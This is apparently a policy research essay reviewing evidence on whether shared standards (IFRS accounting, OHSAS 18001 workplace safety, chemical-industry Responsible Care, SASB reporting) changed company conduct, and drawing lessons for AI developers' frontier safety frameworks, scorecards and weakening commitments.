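Some countries changed their standards and their enforcement at different times. Hong Kong and Sweden adopted IFRS in 2005, but Sweden tightened enforcement in 2007 and Hong Kong in 2008. Turkey adopted IFRS in 2006 and began choosing accounts for review in 2008, with help from the Dutch regulator. In a study that combined these three with a few smaller markets, liquidity improved by about 16 percent after enforcement changed, but there was no reliable gain after the switch to IFRS.

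Japan tightened enforcement without adopting IFRS. In July 2005, after a series of corporate scandals, it moved responsibility for inspecting company disclosures from a regional finance office, which had done little enforcement, to a national securities commission. Liquidity then improved by about 15 percent. Japanese accounting rules differed from IFRS in at least nine major areas, so this gain can't have come from a switch to the common standard.

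The table sets out the main results for the combined measure of liquidity.

| | Enforcement unchanged | Enforcement tightened |
|---|---|---|
| **Standards unchanged** | Companies already using IFRS in other EU countries: no reliable gain | Japan: 15%. Sweden, Hong Kong, Turkey and a few smaller markets: 16%. Companies already using IFRS in the five countries: 20–21% |
| **Standards changed** | Australia, France, Italy and others: no reliable gain | Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK: 18–23% |

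### Why the table can't fully separate the causes

Christensen and colleagues do not claim that enforcement explains everything and standards nothing, though the table alone suggests it. To separate the two effects properly, they would need countries in all four cells, and something like random assignment of the changes in standards and in enforcement. Instead, governments chose both, often together and for related reasons.

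Governments that tighten enforcement may also make other reforms at the same time. Germany introduced stricter rules for auditors in 2005, and Japan's reforms covered auditors and companies' internal controls. These changes could also have reassured investors, so the column headed "Enforcement tightened" may include the effects of several reforms.

Countries also changed enforcement in different ways. Finland had not enforced accounting standards before 2005, whereas Britain already had a panel that handled complaints. Hong Kong's inspectors concentrated on accounts that an auditor had already expressed reservations about. Nobody has a common scale for measuring the strength of these reforms, so it is misleading to subtract one cell of the table from another. In the analysis that includes Japan, liquidity improved by 24 percent in the five countries that changed both standards and enforcement,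 9 points more than in Japan. The extra 9 points might come from combining IFRS with enforcement if Japan's reforms were as strong as theirs, but if Japan's were weaker, enforcement might explain the whole 24 percent.

The researchers also tested directly whether tighter enforcement helped more in countries with IFRS than in Japan. It did when they used the price gap, but the combined measure showed no clear difference. The results in an earlier draft were also less one-sided. *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2012), a summary of that draft, looked at EU countries where IFRS and tighter enforcement came at different times. The price gap suggested that the whole gain came from enforcement, but the number of days on which a share's price did not change suggested modest gains from both.

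The study's main conclusion is that IFRS was unlikely to be an important cause of the gains in liquidity. In his 2015 presentation, Leuz said that the paper "does not show a causal effect of enforcement" and that this had not been its goal. He added that other countries might not get similar results if they changed their enforcement. The study therefore does not prove that stricter inspection makes shares easier to trade, although that is the most plausible reading of its results.

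### The argument that both are necessary

Barth and Israeli (2013) interpret the study's results differently in *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, a discussion published in the same journal. They argue that both IFRS and stricter enforcement improved liquidity, with the largest gains where countries combined them, and conclude that "both are necessary to confer capital market benefits."

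Standards and enforcement are complements if each makes the other more useful. An inspector can't do much with a rule so vague that almost any figure complies, and a precise rule may achieve little if nobody checks compliance. If they are complements, it would be wrong to divide a gain of 20 percent into a part for standards and a part for enforcement, because the effect of each depends on the other.

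Leuz replied that the results for companies already using IFRS are "inconsistent with a joint effect or complementarity." He reasoned that companies that changed both standards and inspectors should have gained more than companies that changed only inspectors. This is a good argument against the idea that IFRS adds a separate benefit, but it is less convincing against the idea that IFRS and inspectors are both necessary. If both are necessary, a company already using IFRS would have gained nothing from it until the inspectors arrived, and would then have received the same benefit, at the same time, as a company that got both at once.

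The next table shows what each theory predicts, assuming that a company gains 20 percent when it has both.

| | Already used IFRS, new inspectors | Switched to IFRS, new inspectors | Japan: own standards, new inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only enforcement matters | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Each adds half | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Both are necessary | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Estimated gain | 20–21% | 17–23% | 15% |

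The estimates are closest to the theory that only enforcement matters. But the evidence against Barth and Israeli's theory, that both standards and enforcement are necessary, comes mostly from Japan, because the two theories predict the same results in the first two columns. Companies that kept local rules in the five European countries might have provided another test. Christensen and colleagues found no gain for them, which would support Barth and Israeli if the new inspectors had targeted these companies, but apparently they did not.

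Japan's experience supports a weaker version of the theory, that enforcement can help even when a country doesn't use the common international standards. It doesn't show that enforcement can work with bad standards or none, because Japan had a developed set of accounting standards of its own.

### Evidence of gains without new enforcement

A more recent study challenges the finding that IFRS did little by itself. Bonsall, Muller and Yu (2024), in *The Liquidity Effects of IFRS Adoption*, suspected that an average obscures the effect on the companies that had the most to gain. If a company's shares are expensive to trade because investors know little about it, better accounts should help it more than they help a company investors already know well.

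They first repeated the earlier analysis on similar data and got broadly the same results. Then they changed the method, because economists had found that difference-in-differences studies can go wrong when companies adopt a rule at different times. Suppose better accounts reduce company A's trading costs by 1 percentage point a year for several years. Company B switches later, and its trading costs also fall by 1 point in the first year. If researchers use A as the comparison for B in that year, they find no difference and wrongly conclude that the rule did nothing.

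Bonsall and colleagues avoided this by using only the six quarters from April 2005 to September 2006. They compared companies whose first IFRS accounts were due from early 2006 with companies that did not have to use IFRS until the end of 2006, or at all. They left out companies that had chosen to adopt IFRS early.

The researchers estimated trading costs from movements in daily share prices. If it costs 2 percent to trade a share, news that changes its value by 1 percent isn't worth trading on, so the price may not move that day. A share whose price often stands still is therefore probably expensive to trade. They also estimated the effect of IFRS at different points in the range of trading costs, as well as the average effect.

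For all adopters together, trading costs fell by 24 percent on average. They fell by 34.2 percent for shares near the expensive end of the range (the 90th percentile) and by 12.5 percent near the cheap end (the 10th percentile), so the expensive shares gained almost three times as much. The results for EU countries were as follows:

| | Average fall in trading costs | Cheap shares | Expensive shares |
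|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement changed with IFRS | 41.2% | 23.2% | 55.3% |
| No such change in enforcement | 18.7% | 6.9% (could be chance) | 29.4% |

The 18.7 percent gain came without a recorded change in enforcement, which contradicts the earlier finding. Bonsall and colleagues accept that well-regulated countries might have improved their enforcement in ways that weren't recorded. They therefore rely most on the results from EU countries with weaker regulators, where trading costs still fell by 8.7 percent on average and by 19.5 percent for expensive shares. They attribute these declines to IFRS itself.

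The average gain of 24 percent is much larger than the 3 to 6 percent that Daske and colleagues found, and it appeared within three quarters. The researchers suggest that their better method explains the difference, but an effect this large and fast needs confirmation.

Their method also can't rule out every change in enforcement. It removes the effect of changes that affect all companies in a country at once, but not the effect of inspectors who examine only the new IFRS accounts. Every EU member had to ensure that companies complied with IFRS. If a regulator quietly assigned a few more staff to read the first IFRS accounts, the effect of their work would look like an effect of the standards.

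The results outside the EU also fit the theory poorly. Trading costs there did not fall on average, and they rose by 8.7 percent for expensive shares, the group that should have benefited most. Bonsall and colleagues suggest that managers of little-known companies may have used IFRS to manipulate their figures. That is possible, but it would mean that IFRS helped little-known companies in some countries and harmed investors in similar companies elsewhere. Bonsall and colleagues did find gains outside the EU in a less strict version of their analysis that kept more companies.

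The study still appears to be a working paper as of December 2026, and nobody seems to have published a reply. It weakens the claim that IFRS had no effect by itself but doesn't yet overturn it.

Evidence from single countries is mixed. *Liquidity and IFRS Adoption in Canada* compared Canadian companies with similar American ones. After Canada adopted IFRS, shares became easier to trade in larger companies and in those that already disclosed information well, but harder to trade in smaller companies and in those that disclosed poorly. Small companies' shares usually cost more to trade, so this is roughly the opposite of the pattern in the EU.

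*The impact of mandatory IFRS reporting on institutional trading costs* found that the gap between quoted buying and selling prices narrowed for large Australian companies, but the costs investors actually paid did not change significantly. This is possibly because high-speed traders offer good prices that disappear before a large investor can use them. Studies that rely on quoted prices may therefore overstate what investors gain.

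Some companies may also have avoided the rules. *A missing link* found signs that companies left regulated stock exchanges because they expected IFRS to cost them more than it was worth. Suppose an exchange has ten companies, nine with a price gap of 2 percent and one with a gap of 12 percent. If that one leaves, the average gap falls from 3 percent to 2 percent, even though no company's shares became easier to trade. The study confirmed that liquidity gains were clustered in countries with new enforcement, but found that these departures also helped explain the changes in liquidity.

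Company departures alone probably don't explain the results in the five countries, because Christensen and colleagues got similar results when they compared each company only with its own earlier record. But a mandate can improve an average by driving away the companies that investors know least about, which the EU did not intend.

### Does enforcement need a common standard?

In both main studies, liquidity improved most in countries that changed their standards and enforcement together. Even in the estimates by Bonsall and colleagues, the average gain was more than twice as large in those countries as in the rest of the EU. Cascino and Gassen also found larger gains in comparability where enforcement was strict. The two main studies differ mainly on whether IFRS alone produced a modest liquidity gain in some EU countries or no real gain.

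It is also unclear whether the new enforcement would have worked, or even existed, without the common standard. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that IFRS may have helped inspectors by being easier to enforce than some local rules, and that most of their tests can't rule this out. They doubt this help was essential, because the five countries had developed their own standards over a long time and several were already close to IFRS. Japan's gain also suggests that inspectors need usable standards, but not necessarily shared ones.

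The other possibility is that IFRS led governments to step up enforcement. A government that has just required every listed company to learn new rules has a good political reason to set up a body to check compliance. The Dutch regulator began reviewing accounts voluntarily in late 2005, more than a year before it had the legal power to do so. Estonia, which had fewer than 20 listed companies, responded to the compliance duty in the EU regulation by assigning one person to check accounts. If IFRS led governments to take such steps, some of the results are due to it, even if its text made little difference. A common AI framework could help in the same way by giving governments a reason to hire inspectors.

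A common standard does not reliably lead countries to change their enforcement. The EU regulation requiring IFRS left each country to decide what counted as appropriate enforcement, and only six made a substantive change to theirs when they introduced IFRS. Japan changed its enforcement because of scandals at home.

Another solution would be to harmonize enforcement too. Prather-Kinsey, De Luca and Phan (2022) propose enforcing IFRS rigorously and uniformly around the world. The EU took a step in that direction with its Transparency Directive, which required each member state to have an authority that examines companies' disclosures. When Christensen and colleagues counted the directive as a change in enforcement, they found that liquidity improved only in countries that already had good regulators.

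## Whether management standards reduce injuries and pollution

Accounting standards such as IFRS are meant to inform investors, and they can do that perfectly without making a dangerous company any safer. Accounting research therefore can't show whether a standard can make a company's conduct safer, which is the purpose of an AI risk framework. But companies have also followed common standards for managing workplace safety and pollution, and researchers have compared those companies' injuries and emissions with other companies'.

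A standard can help outsiders tell safe organizations from dangerous ones, and it can reduce harm, but it can do either without the other. Suppose 2 in every 100 workers get hurt each year at one foundry and 8 in every 100 at another. If only the safer foundry has a certificate and neither changes anything, the certificate helps people decide where to work but doesn't prevent any injuries. If both foundries earn the certificate and halve their injuries, workers are safer, but the certificate doesn't help anyone choose between the two.

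### Injuries before and after certification

OHSAS 18001, like ISO/IEC 42001, is a management-system standard, but it covers workplace safety. A group of certifying bodies published it in 1999. It requires an organization to identify hazards, assess the risks, put controls in place and measure how well they work. An independent auditor checks that the organization does this. A warehouse might list collisions between forklifts and people on foot as a hazard, paint separate lanes for each, train the drivers and count near misses. Certification doesn't require a workplace to reach a particular injury rate.

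The best evidence on whether safety management standards reduce injuries comes from *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024). The paper combines certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification bodies with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury data for individual workplaces.

The study found that the standard attracted workplaces that already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Certification itself reduced total injuries and illnesses by an estimated 20 percent, and cases in which a worker had to change jobs or take on restricted duties by an estimated 24 percent.

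To separate the two, the researchers combined propensity score matching with difference-in-differences. For the matching, they estimated from each workplace's characteristics how likely it was to seek a certificate, then compared certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had been about equally likely to seek one. The table shows why the separation matters, using invented injury rates and the 20 percent effect of certification that Viswanathan and colleagues estimated.

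| Injuries per 100 workers a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces that became certified | 4.0 | 2.88 |
| Workplaces that did not | 5.0 | 4.5 |

Injuries fell by 10 percent at the uncertified workplaces, so the certified ones would probably have gone from 4.0 to 3.6 without a certificate. They reached 2.88, which is 20 percent lower than 3.6. Certification therefore accounts for 0.72 of the 1.62-point gap in the right-hand column, and the other 0.9 is there because safer workplaces chose to certify. Someone who saw only that column would find 36 percent fewer injuries at certified workplaces and might credit the certificate with the whole difference.

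The whole gap between certified and uncertified companies is useful to a company looking for a safe supplier, because it doesn't matter to the company why the supplier is safe. But a government that wants fewer injuries can count only the 0.72 points attributed to certification itself. Compulsory certification might achieve less than that, since companies that wait for a legal deadline may put less effort into it, as many did with IFRS.

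As with the serious adopters of IFRS, some of the improvement may have other causes. A new factory manager who cares about safety might apply for a certificate and replace the most dangerous machines in the same year, and matching can't account for that if nobody recorded it. Still, the study measured injuries at the certified workplaces over many years, so it is much closer to a test of whether standards protect people than any of the accounting evidence.

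### Rule violations at large manufacturers

Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance*, also found an improvement, but they measured violations of safety rules per 10,000 employees, not injuries. They took the violations from a government database. They searched company websites, annual reports and news stories for certificates at 8,477 listed US manufacturers and found 374 companies with at least one. They then dropped companies with missing dates or financial records, which left 211.

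Two years before certification, these companies had 0.089 violations per 10,000 employees, compared with 0.641 across their industries. They were not noticeably better than uncertified companies of similar size and profitability in the same industry, so their lower rate may only reflect that large, profitable companies tend to have few violations. Over the next two years, while they were introducing the standard, their record improved relative to those similar companies by more than chance would explain.

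At 0.089 violations a year, a company with 10,000 employees would have about one every eleven years. A few more or fewer inspections could change such a low figure even if safety stayed the same. The researchers also counted serious and minor violations equally. They treated a company as certified from the date of its first certificate, which in a large company might cover only one of dozens of factories.

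Sales grew mainly in the year after certification, when the median company's growth was 2.6 percentage points higher than expected, possibly because customers were responding to the certificate. But operating income per employee had already begun to rise while the companies were preparing for certification. If they had wanted the certificate only for show, little besides sales should have changed.

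### What a small study can detect

In a factory where 8 of 200 workers get hurt in a typical year, a standard that reduces injuries by 20 percent would lower the expected number to 6.4. But chance alone will often move the number by about 3 in either direction, so nobody could notice the improvement from one year to the next. Across 1,000 such factories, the expected total would fall from 8,000 to 6,400. Chance would typically move that total by only about 90, as long as the injuries are unrelated, so the improvement would be obvious.

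*A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational injury rate* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2017) covered six Iranian manufacturers, three of them certified. Its data span 66 company-years between 1999 and 2009 and include 998 injuries that led to lost working time. The table shows the average number of injuries per 100 employees in the certified companies.

| | Before certification | After certification |
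|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 15.90 | 4.89 |
| Company 2 | 4.11 | 3.79 |
| Company 3 | 3.11 | 3.24 |

Only the first company clearly improved, but its injury rate had already fallen from 20.3 in 1999 to 15.9 in 2001, before it was certified in 2002. Ghahramani and Summala analysed all six companies together and found no sign that injuries were lower in certified years. They concluded that introducing the standard does not guarantee better safety.

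That conclusion is sound, but the study doesn't show that the standard has no effect. It estimates that injuries before certification could have been anywhere from about one-seventh to almost five times the later level, a range that easily includes the 20 percent reduction in the American study. The Iranian records are also incomplete, because departments did not report every injury to the safety office. Ghahramani and Summala suspected that some companies left injuries out on purpose, especially after certification, which would make certification look more effective than it was.

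Even a large sample can leave the effect of certification uncertain. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a Spanish government survey of 5,147 companies, 1,898 of them certified. Certified companies had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 62 at the others, a difference that could be due to chance. After adjusting for industry and size, the researchers found that certification was linked to slightly fewer minor accidents, but the whole analysis explained less than 5 percent of the variation between companies.

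Certified companies had 0.59 fatal accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.05 at uncertified companies. However, deaths are so rare that a few can determine the result. One death in a company with ten employees is a rate of 100 per 1,000. When the researchers compared companies within each of twelve sectors, the difference was too large to attribute to chance in only one, which combined mining with some kinds of manufacturing.

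The Spanish survey took place only once, so it can't show what happened after a company became certified. It does show that selection can run in the opposite direction from that in the American study. Construction had 150 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, and about 45 percent of its companies were certified. Public administration and education had 18 per 1,000, and only 29 percent were certified. Both patterns can hold at once, because companies in dangerous industries may feel the most pressure to show that they take safety seriously, while the safer companies within each industry find it easiest to earn the certificate. Comparing a certified company in one industry with an uncertified one in another therefore can't show what effect the certificate has.

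### The chemical industry's code without outside checks

Chemical companies began Responsible Care, a common standard with no independent auditor, in October 1989. The industry's reputation was collapsing after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. People blamed the whole industry, so an accident at a careless company hurt careful ones too. The US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made the programme a condition of membership.

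Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not set an amount. In 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, pointed out that a company could satisfy this by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a company for falling short, partly because competition law limits how far companies can punish one another.

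King and Lenox set out two theories of what such a programme might do. Members might improve even without penalties, because executives would be embarrassed in front of their peers, the codes would change what managers thought was normal, or companies would share useful methods. Alternatively, poor performers might join to hide among better ones. Without a common code, companies would respond to public pressure differently, and outsiders could learn something from those differences. A code that everybody signs removes the differences, which can make the worst polluters harder to identify. After an accident, a member could also use the code to argue that it had followed normal practice.

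To test these theories, the researchers used the toxic emissions that 3,606 American factories, owned by about 1,500 companies, had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. Since a pound of arsenic is much worse than a pound of rubbing alcohol, they divided the pounds of each chemical released by the size of spill that triggers an emergency report, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol. A factory that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol would score 10 + 1 = 11. They then compared each factory's score with the score they would expect for its size and industry.

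Membership in the programme was a poor sign that a company was clean, because companies that were dirtier than others in their line of business were more likely to belong. Large companies, well-known ones and those that made mostly chemicals were also more likely to belong, as they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

The programme doesn't seem to have made companies cleaner either. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company with its own record, the difference could have been due to chance, but this comparison relies on the few companies that joined or left during the study (membership rose only from 130 to 160 between 1990 and 1996). The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the programme did not speed up its members' emissions cuts, and weak evidence that it slowed them down.

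Responsible Care members improved no faster than they had before 1990, while the rest of the industry sped up. A member could still truthfully have said that pollution had dropped sharply since the programme began, because emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to companies outside it. They also note that their result may understate members' progress. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, or improved in ways that emissions data don't capture, such as preparing for emergencies.

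The nuclear power industry's programme had stronger enforcement. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspected its members and twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, considered it very successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox thought the threat of being reported to the regulator was one reason, but the industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the threat contributed.

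The chemical industry said in a 2002 response to the research that it had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with independent verification (quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes often use outsiders to check compliance and rely on campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members. Responsible Care's early record supports the view that a code without outside checks or outside pressure is likely to disappoint, but it can't show that adding auditors would have been enough.

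### Can reporting alone change what companies do?

The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) wrote reporting standards that are a useful case between IFRS and OHSAS 18001, which work very differently. The SASB standards cover matters such as pollution and worker safety. For each industry, they identify the issues likely to affect companies' finances and specify how to measure them. An airline, for example, reports greenhouse gas emissions, and an online shop reports on data privacy. The standards don't require either company to do better. Since August 2022 they have belonged to the IFRS Foundation, which also oversees IFRS.

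A reporting standard can still affect what companies do. *Adoption of CSR and Sustainability Reporting Standards* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2019), which grew out of a report the three wrote for SASB, explains that companies may change their behavior because they expect investors and others to react to the figures. If a mining company has to publish its injury rate beside its rivals', its managers may buy safer equipment before any investor complains.

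Bochkay, Choi and Hales tested this idea on companies that voluntarily adopted the SASB standards. *The Real Impact of Voluntary ESG Disclosure Standards*, their 2022 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that more than 400 listed American companies used the standards between 2015 and 2020. In the following years, these companies had fewer injuries, less pollution and fewer damaging incidents than other companies. The differences in injuries and pollution were larger in industries where SASB had identified the issue as financially important. The researchers interpreted this as evidence that "what gets voluntarily disclosed gets managed." Hales was then a member of the board that had taken over the standards, and Bochkay was an academic fellow there.

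But the companies chose to adopt the standards, and their reasons could explain much of the result. Bochkay, Choi and Hales (2022), in *When companies choose their reporting standards*, found that companies were more likely to adopt if they were large, already published sustainability reports, had rivals that used the standards or had shareholders who cared about sustainability. Those shareholders might persuade a company to publish its injury rate and to make its factories safer. Injuries would then fall after adoption even if the standards had no effect.

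The larger differences in some industries don't rule this out. SASB is likely to call worker safety important in mining and unlikely to do so in software, but mines also have many more injuries to prevent, and their shareholders have more reason to ask about safety.

The researchers have since described their results more cautiously. Their original title included "real effects", while the version they revised in February 2026 has "associated outcomes" instead. The revised abstract links adoption to fewer violations, lower greenhouse gas emissions and less pollution, but no longer lists injuries. The study makes it plausible that reporting can lead to safer conduct, but its evidence that this happens is weaker than the evidence on OHSAS 18001.

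### Decoupling

Organizational researchers use "decoupling" for two different failures. In the first, an organization has a policy but doesn't carry it out. In the warehouse with separate lanes for forklifts, drivers might ignore the lanes whenever they are in a hurry. In the second, people follow the policy but it doesn't serve its purpose. The drivers might keep to their lanes while most injuries come from boxes falling off shelves. An auditor who watches the drivers can detect the first failure but not the second.

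To tell the two apart, researchers have to observe what staff do, as well as whether the organization has a certificate and how much harm it causes. Aravind and Christmann did this in 2011 for ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of OHSAS 18001. Overall, certified facilities had about the same environmental performance as uncertified ones. Only the certified facilities that implemented the standard well performed better. Heras-Saizarbitoria and his co-authors cite this work among studies showing that such standards depend heavily on how companies implement them.

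This is mainly evidence that some facilities did not carry out their policies. Facilities that followed the standard's requirements closely did better than the rest, which we would not expect if the requirements were useless. The result resembles the split between serious and label adopters of IFRS and has the same weakness. A well-run factory is likely to implement a standard carefully and also to pollute less for other reasons.

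The other studies say less about which failure occurred:

| | What the study measured besides adoption | What it shows about decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Injuries and illnesses | Neither failure was common enough to cancel the average benefit |
| Lo and colleagues | Violations of safety rules | Companies changed some practices, but this may not have prevented injuries |
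| Ghahramani and Summala | Injuries | Two of three companies may have had either failure, or a benefit too small to detect |
| Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues | Accidents | The researchers suspect that many companies adopted the standard for show, but did not observe practice |
| King and Lenox | Toxic emissions | Either failure could explain the result |
| Bochkay and colleagues | Violations, emissions and pollution | No sign of either failure on average, unless selection explains the improvement |

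Responsible Care was open to both failures. Nobody checked compliance, so a company could sign the codes and ignore them. The codes also set no limits on emissions, so a company could follow them conscientiously and still reduce the wrong kind of waste. Independent auditors would have helped with the first problem, but fixing the second required changing the codes, for example by adding a target for the most toxic chemicals.

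Policies that people follow but that achieve nothing are hardest to detect when outsiders can't easily see what an organization does or measure the results, as with rare disasters. Ghahramani and Summala cite a study of South African mines, where an international safety rating system did not reduce deaths, and mention a large explosion at an Esso plant that had a safety management system. Good procedures can prevent hundreds of cuts and falls at a plant without fixing a fault that later destroys it. The 20 percent reduction in injuries under OHSAS 18001 is therefore weak evidence that a similar standard would prevent catastrophes, which are the main concern of frontier safety frameworks.

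Accident records would take a long time to show whether a management standard prevents major explosions. Suppose 500 certified plants would each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a major explosion every year without the standard. Over ten years, the expected number of explosions is five if the standard has no effect, and two or three if it halves the risk. But even if it has no effect, there is about a 12 percent chance of two explosions or fewer, so a decade of good results could still be luck.

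## What AI developers do and report under shared frameworks

Most studies of AI developers score what the companies publish, because nobody keeps a record for them like workplace injury counts, which researchers can check before and after a company adopts a standard. The scores help outsiders compare developers, but they are weaker evidence on whether a shared framework changed what any developer did.

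### Scores for promises and frameworks

In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and nine more companies had signed by July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, to protect the weights (the files that contain a trained model) and to report what their models could and couldn't do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence on each. Their search ended in December 2024, so the scores don't reflect later disclosures. The average score was 53 percent, and companies ranged from 13 percent (Apple) to 83 percent (OpenAI).

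That doesn't mean the average company kept about half of its promises, because the scores depended on what companies published, and only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information. A company could protect its model weights well, say nothing about it and score zero on weight security. Of the 16 companies, 11 did score zero on it. The weight security commitment also hardly suited some signatories, which develop few models of their own. Apple had signed only five months before the search ended.

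The study also can't show that the commitments changed anything, because nobody had scored the companies before they signed. The six highest-scoring companies all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of advanced models, and may have been testing their models even without the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments require companies to report what they did, especially what they would not have done otherwise.

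Companies' 2024 promise in Seoul to publish safety frameworks is easier to check, because a company either has published one or hasn't. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies and named six other signatories that had not published one, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI. Both still lacked a full framework in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which lists Zhipu as Z.ai, its newer name.

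Stelling and her co-authors at the research organization SaferAI scored companies on 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths. A company that promises only to avoid "severe" harm gets little credit. A promise that begins "we may consider" scores lower than one that begins "we will".

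The frameworks scored between 8 percent (Cohere) and 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. The scores are low partly because the researchers used a demanding standard, which they call aspirational. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, which could be a source of bias. But the researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them for bias.

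They also calculated that a company would score 54 percent if it copied the best provision that any of the 12 had for each criterion. This is a rough estimate of how well the texts could score if developers harmonized upwards.

| | Median | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as risk officers and audits | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
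| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

Copying others' practices would help AI developers most with governance, where they can borrow from banks and nuclear operators. It would help least with analysing risks, possibly because good methods don't exist yet. A common framework can only spread methods that someone has already worked out.

Better framework text might not lead to better practice either. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from a company outside the five leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, but also that a company with less capable models faces less pressure to follow its own framework. A company can easily promise to stop at a dangerous threshold if it doesn't expect to get near it.

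The *AI Safety Index* covers nine companies and 37 indicators, which go beyond frameworks to include test results, whistleblower policies and survey answers. It uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, and seven experts graded each company. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades for safety frameworks alone ranged from B- to F.

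The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its experts could weigh the evidence as they saw fit. Their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

| | Companies | Criteria | Lowest and highest result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | 30 | 13% and 83% | 2023 to December 2024 |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 | 65 | 8% and 34% | Frameworks from 2025 or earlier |
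| Future of Life Institute | 9 | 37 | F and C+ | Up to June 2026 |

The scorecards sometimes rank developers differently. Stelling and her co-authors scored Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind, 21 percent to 20, because Meta's framework was more specific about how it would model and monitor risks. AI Lab Watch, which also counts work such as published safety research, gave DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. The Future of Life Institute also ranks DeepMind higher. Neither ranking is wrong, but a customer who doesn't know what each scorecard counts is in much the same position as a shopper facing several environmental labels.

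### Similar risks, weaker promises

Legal requirements have started to make developers' frameworks cover the same risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both the framework that California law requires and the public summary of the framework that the EU code requires. It covers the code's four risks and cites ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework as influences. Google DeepMind has also widened its framework to include manipulation and models that act against their developers' intentions.

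This is an example of the saving that supporters of harmonization promise. OpenAI still keeps its older Preparedness Framework for its own approach, which it says sometimes goes beyond what the law requires.

Documents that cover the same risks can treat them in different depth. OpenAI's new document defines three tiers of danger each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may well be right, but a reader who checks only that all four risks have headings would overestimate OpenAI's progress on manipulation.

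While coverage widened, several developers weakened their commitments. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's framework from 2025. In February, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August, it had dropped the first commitment and changed the second to "we may notify".

Google DeepMind's revision in the same year removed details that outsiders could have checked. One threshold had been a model's ability to speed up AI research to, for example, twice the pace of 2020–2024, but the new version refers only to "historical rates". The revision also replaced the names of three internal councils that might review decisions with a reference to an "appropriate governance function".

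A company can become stricter in practice while its framework becomes vaguer, and some of the old thresholds may have been badly chosen. Stelling and her co-authors accept this but note that outsiders can't tell an improvement from a retreat if the company doesn't explain the change. The law could encourage vagueness, because California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. That gives the developer's lawyers a reason to write "may" instead of "will" so that the framework commits the company to less.

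Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic (2026) said that more than two years of experience had shown both the benefits and the shortcomings of the old policy, and that the new one would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The policy is now stricter about reporting. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes regular risk reports, a public safety roadmap and rules for external review.

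In its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the British research organization GovAI welcomed the new reports, though they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain a commitment it wouldn't follow. It worried most that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

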